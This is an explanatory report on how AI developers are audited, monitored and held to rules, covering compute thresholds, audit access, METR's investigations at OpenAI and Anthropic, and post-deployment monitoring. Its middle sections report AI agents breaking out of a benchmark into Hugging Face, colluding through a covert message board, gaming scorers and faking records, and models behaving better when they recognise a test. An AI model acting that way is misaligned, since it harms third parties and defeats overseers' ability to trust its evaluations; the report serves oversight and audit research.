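# Auditing, Monitoring and Enforcement Tools for AI as a Strategic Capacity

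## What are auditing, monitoring and enforcement tools for AI, and in what sense are they strategic?

Auditing, monitoring and enforcement tools for AI are the methods, software and hardware that governments, companies and outside experts use to check whether an AI developer follows a rule, and to act if it does not. They range from a checklist to a circuit on a chip, and many exist only as proposals. They matter more now that some rules on AI carry penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

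A country or company that can check what others do with AI, and stop them, might also gain an advantage over those that cannot. Whether it does is an empirical question. Answering it requires careful use of terms, because "audit", "verification" and "leadership" each have several ordinary meanings.

### One rule, from detection to penalty

An audit is an examination of an AI system or company against stated criteria, at a given time, by someone other than the team that built it. The criteria are essential. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, a 2026 survey of twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, counts a legal duty to audit only if the law specifies what the audit examines. Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation of a system, company or stock of hardware while it operates.

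Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from assessment. For example, finding out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while checking a company's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. An enforcement tool is a technical means of preventing, stopping or penalising a breach, such as cutting off access to computing power. Assurance is the broader process of measuring and communicating whether people can trust an AI system, and it includes testing, audit and certification.

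A government could ban training runs above a set size unless the developer carries out a safety test. The closest rule in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations with decimal numbers, the usual measure of compute). The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

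Monitoring is first needed to detect the run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours and power draw for billing. If a chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, it performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes roughly 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips working for a month. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer using that much. It can also run software that distinguishes AI training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who were trying to hide their training. But no cloud company has the full record if a developer splits the run among three of them or uses its own data centre.

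Suppose the developer reports a run of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the limit. Checking that figure is verification, where existing rules are weak. Ansari reviewed the EU's threshold, the American reporting order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found that all three relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. Reuel and colleagues describe one possible check. The developer saves digital fingerprints of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the run, and a verifier uses computers that both sides trust to check that the recorded run would have produced the finished model. Randomness in training and the size of the largest models are still obstacles to this method.

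The government can't learn about the safety test from the size of the run. It needs an audit to check whether the test took place, whether it covered the dangers the rule names, and whether the company acted on the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that answering such questions seriously requires deep access to non-public information. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Monitoring therefore has to resume after the audit.

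The final step is the penalty. A cloud company could suspend the developer's account, and some researchers have proposed chips that halt at a preset number of operations. These are enforcement tools in the strict sense, whereas a fine is a legal sanction for which the tools help supply evidence. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission unit responsible for such matters, now has a range of increasingly severe legal powers. It can request documents, evaluate a model and demand access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The office has started with the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

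The chances of success at each step of enforcement multiply. If a regulator has an 80% chance of noticing an illegal run, a 50% chance of proving it and a 50% chance of then imposing the full fine, the developer faces a 20% risk of that fine. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of €300 million then has an expected cost of €60 million. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if skipping the test is worth more than that. In this example, making proof certain deters as much as doubling the fine.

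Real arrangements often include only some of these steps. In December 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The agreement provides for audits but no penalties. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

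### What the tools act on

The rule about training runs mostly concerns compute. Reuel and colleagues offer a broader framework that combines the targets people govern with the capacities they need to govern them. The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of a system in the real world). Four of the six capacities apply to each target separately: assessment, access, verification, and security, which means protection against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. The other two apply to all the targets together. Operationalisation turns principles and laws into technical procedures, and ecosystem monitoring tracks how AI and its effects develop overall.

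One tool for each target gives an idea of the range.

- **Data:** the ROOTS Search Tool lets researchers look through the text behind the language model BLOOM, which is assessment. It covers that one collection of 1.6 terabytes, while FineWeb, another training dataset, holds 45.
- **Compute:** trusted servers could time a chip's replies to verify roughly where it is.
- **Models:** protected hardware combined with cryptography could let an outside evaluator test a model without ever seeing its unencrypted weights, the numbers that make it work. This is a form of access that guards against copying.
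- **Deployment:** an auditor could have protected computers issue a certificate for the exact system examined. Users would get a certificate with each answer, and a mismatch would reveal that the company had changed something since the audit.

Only the first of these tools is in everyday use. The certificate scheme, for instance, slows computation considerably, and companies may update their systems more often than auditors can re-examine them. Reuel and colleagues say that many of the tools they list are hypothetical, and they don't claim that anyone can build them. They add that some could be used for surveillance as well as oversight, since hardware that reports large training runs might also report on people with legitimate uses for the same chips.

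The map covers only technical work and treats company processes, such as safety reviews, as a separate target. The paper compares the field to regulatory technology (RegTech) in finance, which is software that banks use to meet rules and show that they do. Finance has had such software for longer, so it is a useful place to look for evidence.

### What auditors have to work with

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count of existing audit tools. The researchers held 27 interviews with 35 people who do or support AI audits, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities, charities and newsrooms. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they also collected 390 tools, which include documents as well as software. They started from audit studies, news articles and official reports, then ran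 targeted searches where they had few examples. They grouped the tools into seven stages of an audit.

| Stage | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Find systems and harms worth investigating |
| Standards | 184 | Set the criteria, through principles, checklists and templates |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Give controlled access to a company's model or data |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather evidence from outside the company |
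| Performance analysis | 116 | Measure accuracy and fairness, explain outputs |
| Audit communication | 2 | Present results to a wider audience |
| Advocacy | 13 | Organise a response to the findings |

(The figures add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve several stages. A summary table in the same paper has slightly higher numbers, with the same pattern.)

Ojewale and colleagues conclude that tools are concentrated on evaluation, which in their scheme covers standards and performance analysis. Those two stages account for 300 entries, against 58 for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change. Even the figure of 300 makes the field look better equipped than it is, because the standards group includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of the tools in that group contain any code or data. An auditor checking a rule would find plenty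 of advice on what a good system looks like and plenty of software for measuring one, but little help in deciding which system to examine or what to do with a bad result. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports.

The interviews support this. Auditors said they struggled to get trustworthy data, and that companies which provide access also control what an auditor sees. Journalists and other outsiders often built their own software to collect evidence, but it kept breaking, and they worried about lawsuits. On consequences, one interviewee from a civil society group said "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties" as to design the audit. Most of what the auditors wanted at this stage did not exist yet.

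The count is incomplete because the researchers could list only tools that somebody had publicised, so it largely misses those that companies and regulators use privately. The researchers also searched mainly in English and recruited interviewees through their own networks, all of them in North America and Europe. The collection ends in 2023, before much of the current work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and those close behind them.

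A later review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), sorted 226 tools and also found that most were aimed at designers and developers, with far fewer for leaders, users or the people an AI system affects. It is only partly independent evidence, since it drew on the earlier collection among others, and it left out tools meant for governments. More worryingly, only 36.3% of the tools came with any sign that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and the review counted even a hypothetical case study as a check.

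### Three kinds of leadership

"AI leadership" can mean being ahead in model capability, in market share for models, chips and services, or in influence over rules and standards. On capability, Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Influence means that others adopt the leader's rules or ways of testing, whether they want to or not.

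A country or bloc can lead in one of these ways without leading in another. The AI Act applies to non-European companies that supply the European market, so the EU can shape how an American developer documents its models without having a rival model of its own. The different kinds of lead can also conflict. A country that bans the sale of its best chips to a competitor may protect its lead in capability but reduce its chip makers' market share. A claim that a tool "helps a country lead in AI" therefore means very little unless it specifies the kind of lead.

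### Four routes to an advantage

Auditing, monitoring and enforcement tools may be strategic because they help a government make AI developers follow its rules. A government that cannot check compliance depends on what companies choose to tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reports. Staff are also scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers began. The claim to test is that developers break the same rule less often where the government has better tools for checking. The claim fails if breaches are just as common there, or if developers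 move the work abroad. Other countries have little reason to copy a rule that nobody follows, so the advantage at stake is mainly influence over their rules.

Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an edge with governments and regulated industries, and insurers to use audit results when they price AI risks. Without audits, they argue, a careless company can make the same safety promises as a careful one at lower cost. Several of them work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, and would benefit if this came true. If they are right, audited developers should win more contracts or pay lower premiums than similar developers without an audit. A stronger, national version of the claim is that a country with a strong testing industry should sell those services abroad, attract AI companies, or see other countries adopt its methods. This would give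 the country a lead in market share or influence without requiring it to build the best models.

**Denying rivals inputs.** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari notes that these controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot chips shipped through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls don't provide these abilities, but chip-level tools might. Calling the tools strategic in this sense requires evidence that better enforcement reduces the computing power a rival obtains, and separate evidence that the reduction sets back the rival's models. A fall in smuggling would show only the first. The rival might still find other suppliers or get more out of the chips it has.

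These tools could be strategic by letting rivals check whether each side is keeping an agreement. Two rivals might both prefer a limit on AI development to an unrestrained race, yet refuse to sign because neither could tell whether the other was cheating. Researchers have proposed international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Ansari finds that such schemes depend on tools that do not yet exist at the required standard, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. If verification is the obstacle, rivals would accept and keep limits with reliable verification that they would reject without it. This claim would be wrong if they turned down a deal they could check because they wanted to win the race or disagreed about the danger. An agreement need not put anyone ahead. It might instead freeze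 an existing lead in capability, which the country behind would have good reason to oppose.

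## How is an AI model or company audited, and how much access does an auditor need?

All four routes to an advantage depend on somebody being able to find out what an AI developer has done. The main tool for examining models and companies is the audit, whose terms the auditor and the company negotiate in advance. Those terms largely determine what the auditor can find, because the company holds nearly all the evidence and has commercial and security reasons to keep some of it private.

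In a typical audit, the auditor and the company first agree on the scope (the questions the audit will answer) and on what the auditor may see. The auditor then tests the model, reads documents, interviews staff and writes up the findings. The company often reviews the text before publication.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while running as large numbers of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI then let three outside researchers in to investigate for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work, which went through the same stages as an audit but was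 strictly an investigation, because the team had questions to answer and no criteria to apply.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. The period also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report therefore explains in detail what the agents did but hardly addresses whether OpenAI should have prevented it. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike for other parts of its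 inquiry, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes for itself as it reasons). It also received 1.2 million entries from a software cache that the agents had turned into a message board. It could not query the main model involved, an internal prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The researchers also had to request data from OpenAI's systems because they could not fetch it themselves.

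OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted the gaps in drafts of its report, and OpenAI invited it back twice, eventually providing 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. To check that the larger set was reasonably complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Cross-checks like this are one of the few ways to test a company's evidence without relying on the company's own assurances, although here OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

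The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets.

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as specified, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that it had made some drafting choices partly out of worry that companies might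 stop inviting investigators in. That is a reason for some caution in reading the report, even though METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions.

### What each kind of access reveals

The Hugging Face team worked mostly from records. Other audits start from the model itself, and the questions an auditor can answer then depend on the kind of access they have. For example, a company might claim that its chatbot refuses to help people break into computers.

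With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the replies. If 1,000 attempts to get prohibited help all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. At a million such attempts a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 successes daily. A bigger problem is that the result is only weak evidence about tricks the auditor never thought to try.

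An auditor can learn somewhat more from a model's output probabilities than from its text alone. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece it calculates how likely every possible continuation is. With those probabilities, an auditor can tell from a single query whether a refusal had a 99.9% chance of appearing or a 70% chance. The replies look the same in both cases, but a chatbot with a 70% chance of refusing would start to help in about 30% of repeated attempts.

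Internal activations are the numbers a model computes in its layers as it produces a reply. An auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to detect patterns in them, such as one that tends to accompany false statements. Full white-box access also includes the weights, which lets the auditor briefly retrain the model to test how easily its refusals can be removed.

Training records cover what data the developer trained the model on, which behaviour it rewarded and how much compute it used. An auditor can use them to check whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case the model may have memorised the refusals. An auditor can also use them to check a compute figure like the one that triggers the EU's rules on systemic risk. The finished model contains no dependable record of its training data or the compute used to train it.

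### Measuring what access is worth

Companies resist each increase in access, so it helps to know how much each one improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in simulated audits. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied its access, starting with the model's final answer, then adding the output scores and then hidden layers, from the output end inwards. They also varied the number of queries and the auditor's compute, meaning the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices. Their contour charts show the best of the 64 runs, so they slightly overstate how well the auditor usually does.

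| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must determine | The difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer passed on the model's real answer | Whether a chatbot's reply is a lie |
| Models examined | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
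| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access, up to one hidden layer |

A classifier here is a program that outputs yes or no. If it outputs yes for 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. The researchers trained the probes on 1,155 of the 1,650 classifiers and tested them on 253 others. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little reason to look inside the model.

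In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar query for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

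Probes that received only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. The raw output score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together these raised the average score to about 0.69, which is still weak detection. In a variant where the researchers did not match the confidence of the swapped answers, the raw output score alone gave near-perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how careful the cheater is.

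The lie detection task used real language models that had been asked whether simple statements were true, sometimes with a hidden instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The researchers had 5,010 to 5,432 transcripts for each model. The probe received the question and the reply but never the instruction. The first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

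Goyal and colleagues present such results as level curves, which join the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. In the lie detection task, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Adding the layer to 100 transcripts therefore improved the audit slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts. If a company refuses to share the layer, an auditor could come close to the same quality by asking for thirty times as many transcripts. The layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98, higher than any number of transcripts tested without the layer. In the manipulation task, an auditor with only the yes-or-no answers could not make up for limited access with more queries, because extra queries did not help.

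The researchers suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over the whole bundle in this way. That seems sensible for fairness audits but risky for lie detection, because the curves hold only for the kinds of lies used to train the probe. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model chose a wrong option after a user stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Extra transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes were picking up signs that a model was obeying an instruction to lie. Results also varied by model. Using the text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access requirement based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

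Two of the study's three tasks used tiny networks with five inputs, and a real auditor does not have a labeled set of lies. The study also uses "compute" in a narrow sense. A bigger probe rarely helped detect lies, but METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits to read the Hugging Face transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments). OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits, which METR found very helpful.

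### Looking for an unknown fault

A probe for lies is useful to someone who already suspects lying, but auditors also have to look for faults that nobody has described. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other groups try to work out what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to black-box access did not.

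This is good evidence that deep access can be decisive. It doesn't show which part of the access made the difference, because the access included both the weights and the training data. A company that offered its weights but withheld its training records could not cite this result as proof that its auditor had enough access. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of lie detectors in which those that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that did not.

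Searching through a model or its records by hand takes a very long time, so auditors increasingly give the work to other AI systems. In the recent Hugging Face investigation, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, often with one AI agent directing many others, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when an attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the AI's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

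METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the team was asking the model to report on misconduct by its own copies. The researchers saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

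### When a model recognises the test

Auditors who test a model's behaviour assume that it will act the same way in real use. If the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better in tests, the result will be too favourable. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of ordinary conversations, recognises a share *q* of test conversations, and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will measure *r* × (1 − *q*). With *r* at 2% and *q* at 80%, the measured rate is 0.4%, so 1,000 tests turn up about 4 failures instead of 20. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

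Models often seem able to tell when they are being evaluated (Needham et al., 2025, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). This matters even if a model has no plan to deceive anyone, because training may just reward good behaviour on prompts that look like tests. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the safety benchmarks that companies report.

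The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a benchmark, and their reasoning was full of guesses about what the scorer would check. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious trials. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their chains of thought and did not appear to disguise them, so the researchers could follow what the agents were doing.

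Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main defences against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Auditors can also build tests from real conversations and real software, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. With white-box access, they can look for an internal pattern that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. They can also study records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. These defences are all partial, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and suppressing one pattern may disturb others. Most of them also need more than black-box access, so auditors have a reason to ask for greater access even when the property they want to measure is visible in the outputs.

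### Four levels of assurance

Because auditors' access varies so much, readers shouldn't give every audit the same weight. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice when they wrote in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. Such an audit can rule out some faults in that system, on the assumption that the company's information is true.
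- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements, and it takes in risks across the whole company. It can rule out more of the cases in which a sound model hides a badly run organisation.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** can rule out materially significant deception by the company itself.

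They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. A government therefore cannot yet get assurance that would hold up against a developer determined to cheat.

METR's shorter evaluations of Anthropic's models look like work at the lower end of the scale. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tests to set an upper limit on its abilities, and METR drew partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR supplemented this with ten business days of access to the model,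 with its reasoning visible. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. As models become too capable for the available tests, an auditor depends more on the developer's records and staff, so access to the company becomes at least as important as access to the model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved much deeper access to a company. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which it could not have learned by testing a single model. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on outside auditors in September, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company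 equipment, desks and internal tools.

METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

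Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called that figure substantially uncertain.

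Access was most clearly useful for comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding twofold overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report could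 not have made that criticism confidently.

Readers of the assessment can examine the benchmark estimate but not most of what persuaded the evaluators. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. At OpenAI, METR had seen far less of the company but could publish most of what mattered to its conclusions.

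### The argument over confidentiality

A company may have different reasons for keeping a secret from the auditor and from the public. It may not want to tell the auditor because the secret could leak. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary black-box access to infer details of a model's design, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation. Auditors are also attractive targets for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models, and others later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses.

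Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarise it for them. The METR cases suggest that on-site arrangements can work. Two leading developers let evaluators in and gave them much non-public material, though each developer chose for itself how much to show.

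Publication is the harder problem. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. The argument against publishing the evidence itself is strongest for a subject like research acceleration, because a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help competitors do the same, adding to the speed that worries the evaluators.

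An auditor with confidential access can still reach a critical conclusion. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models and found the redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

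Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, still thinks evidence about risk should be public. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Standards can't develop if outsiders see only the judgement and not the grounds for it. The lack of settled methods also weakens the comparison with financial audits, where investors can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the invoices because accountants share rules for reaching it. In the Anthropic case, METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot judge how likely that is.

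Cotra's argument is stronger on the science, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have published everything. Some remedies fall between secrecy and full disclosure. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. METR negotiates the right to say when a company has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. A company could also let a second evaluator read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

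## How are AI systems monitored once they are in use?

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it, but people may rely on the result for much longer. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether such evidence lasts. In September 2025, the study gave models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral the same start-up pitch thousands of times, varying the founder's name and university, and asked how much to invest. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired the models it had tested, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service the study had used.

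Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. When retested with identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37, and its preference for French names over White American ones had fallen from 0.30 to about zero. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model itself or only how the company ran it.

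The bias towards elite universities appeared in every model and every run, but its form changed. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. The gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor using the old report would have checked the amounts and missed most of the problem. Developers promised between zero and six months' notice of model changes, and gave less than they had promised in the two cases Facchini could check. Facchini recommends that every response include the model version and that systems be audited again whenever the model changes.

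*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that most AI systems combine several models with data pipelines and other software, and a change to any of these can alter the result. New uses also expose new faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a model on long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring that follows an agent's work from start to finish.

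Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing things such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Even medicine is far from doing this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

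Five tools do most of the monitoring, or would do it if companies adopted them.

| Tool | What it records | Who sees the record | Rule it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs, actions and times of use | The developer and the organisation using the system; authorities on request | EU traceability rules for high-risk AI |
| Screening | Interactions that look like a breach | The developer, sometimes its business customer | Mostly the developer's own terms and safety policies |
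| Agent identifiers | Which agent acted, and for whom | The website or service that the agent contacts | Mostly proposals, meant to help assign responsibility |
| Content marks | That a model made or edited the content | Anyone with a suitable detector | EU and Californian transparency laws |
| Incident reports | Serious failures, after the event | Authorities, developers, sometimes the public | EU duties to report serious incidents |

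### Activity logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The most detailed requirements cover remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which image produced a match and who verified the result. If police stopped the wrong person, an investigator could use the log to find the image and question the officer who confirmed the match.

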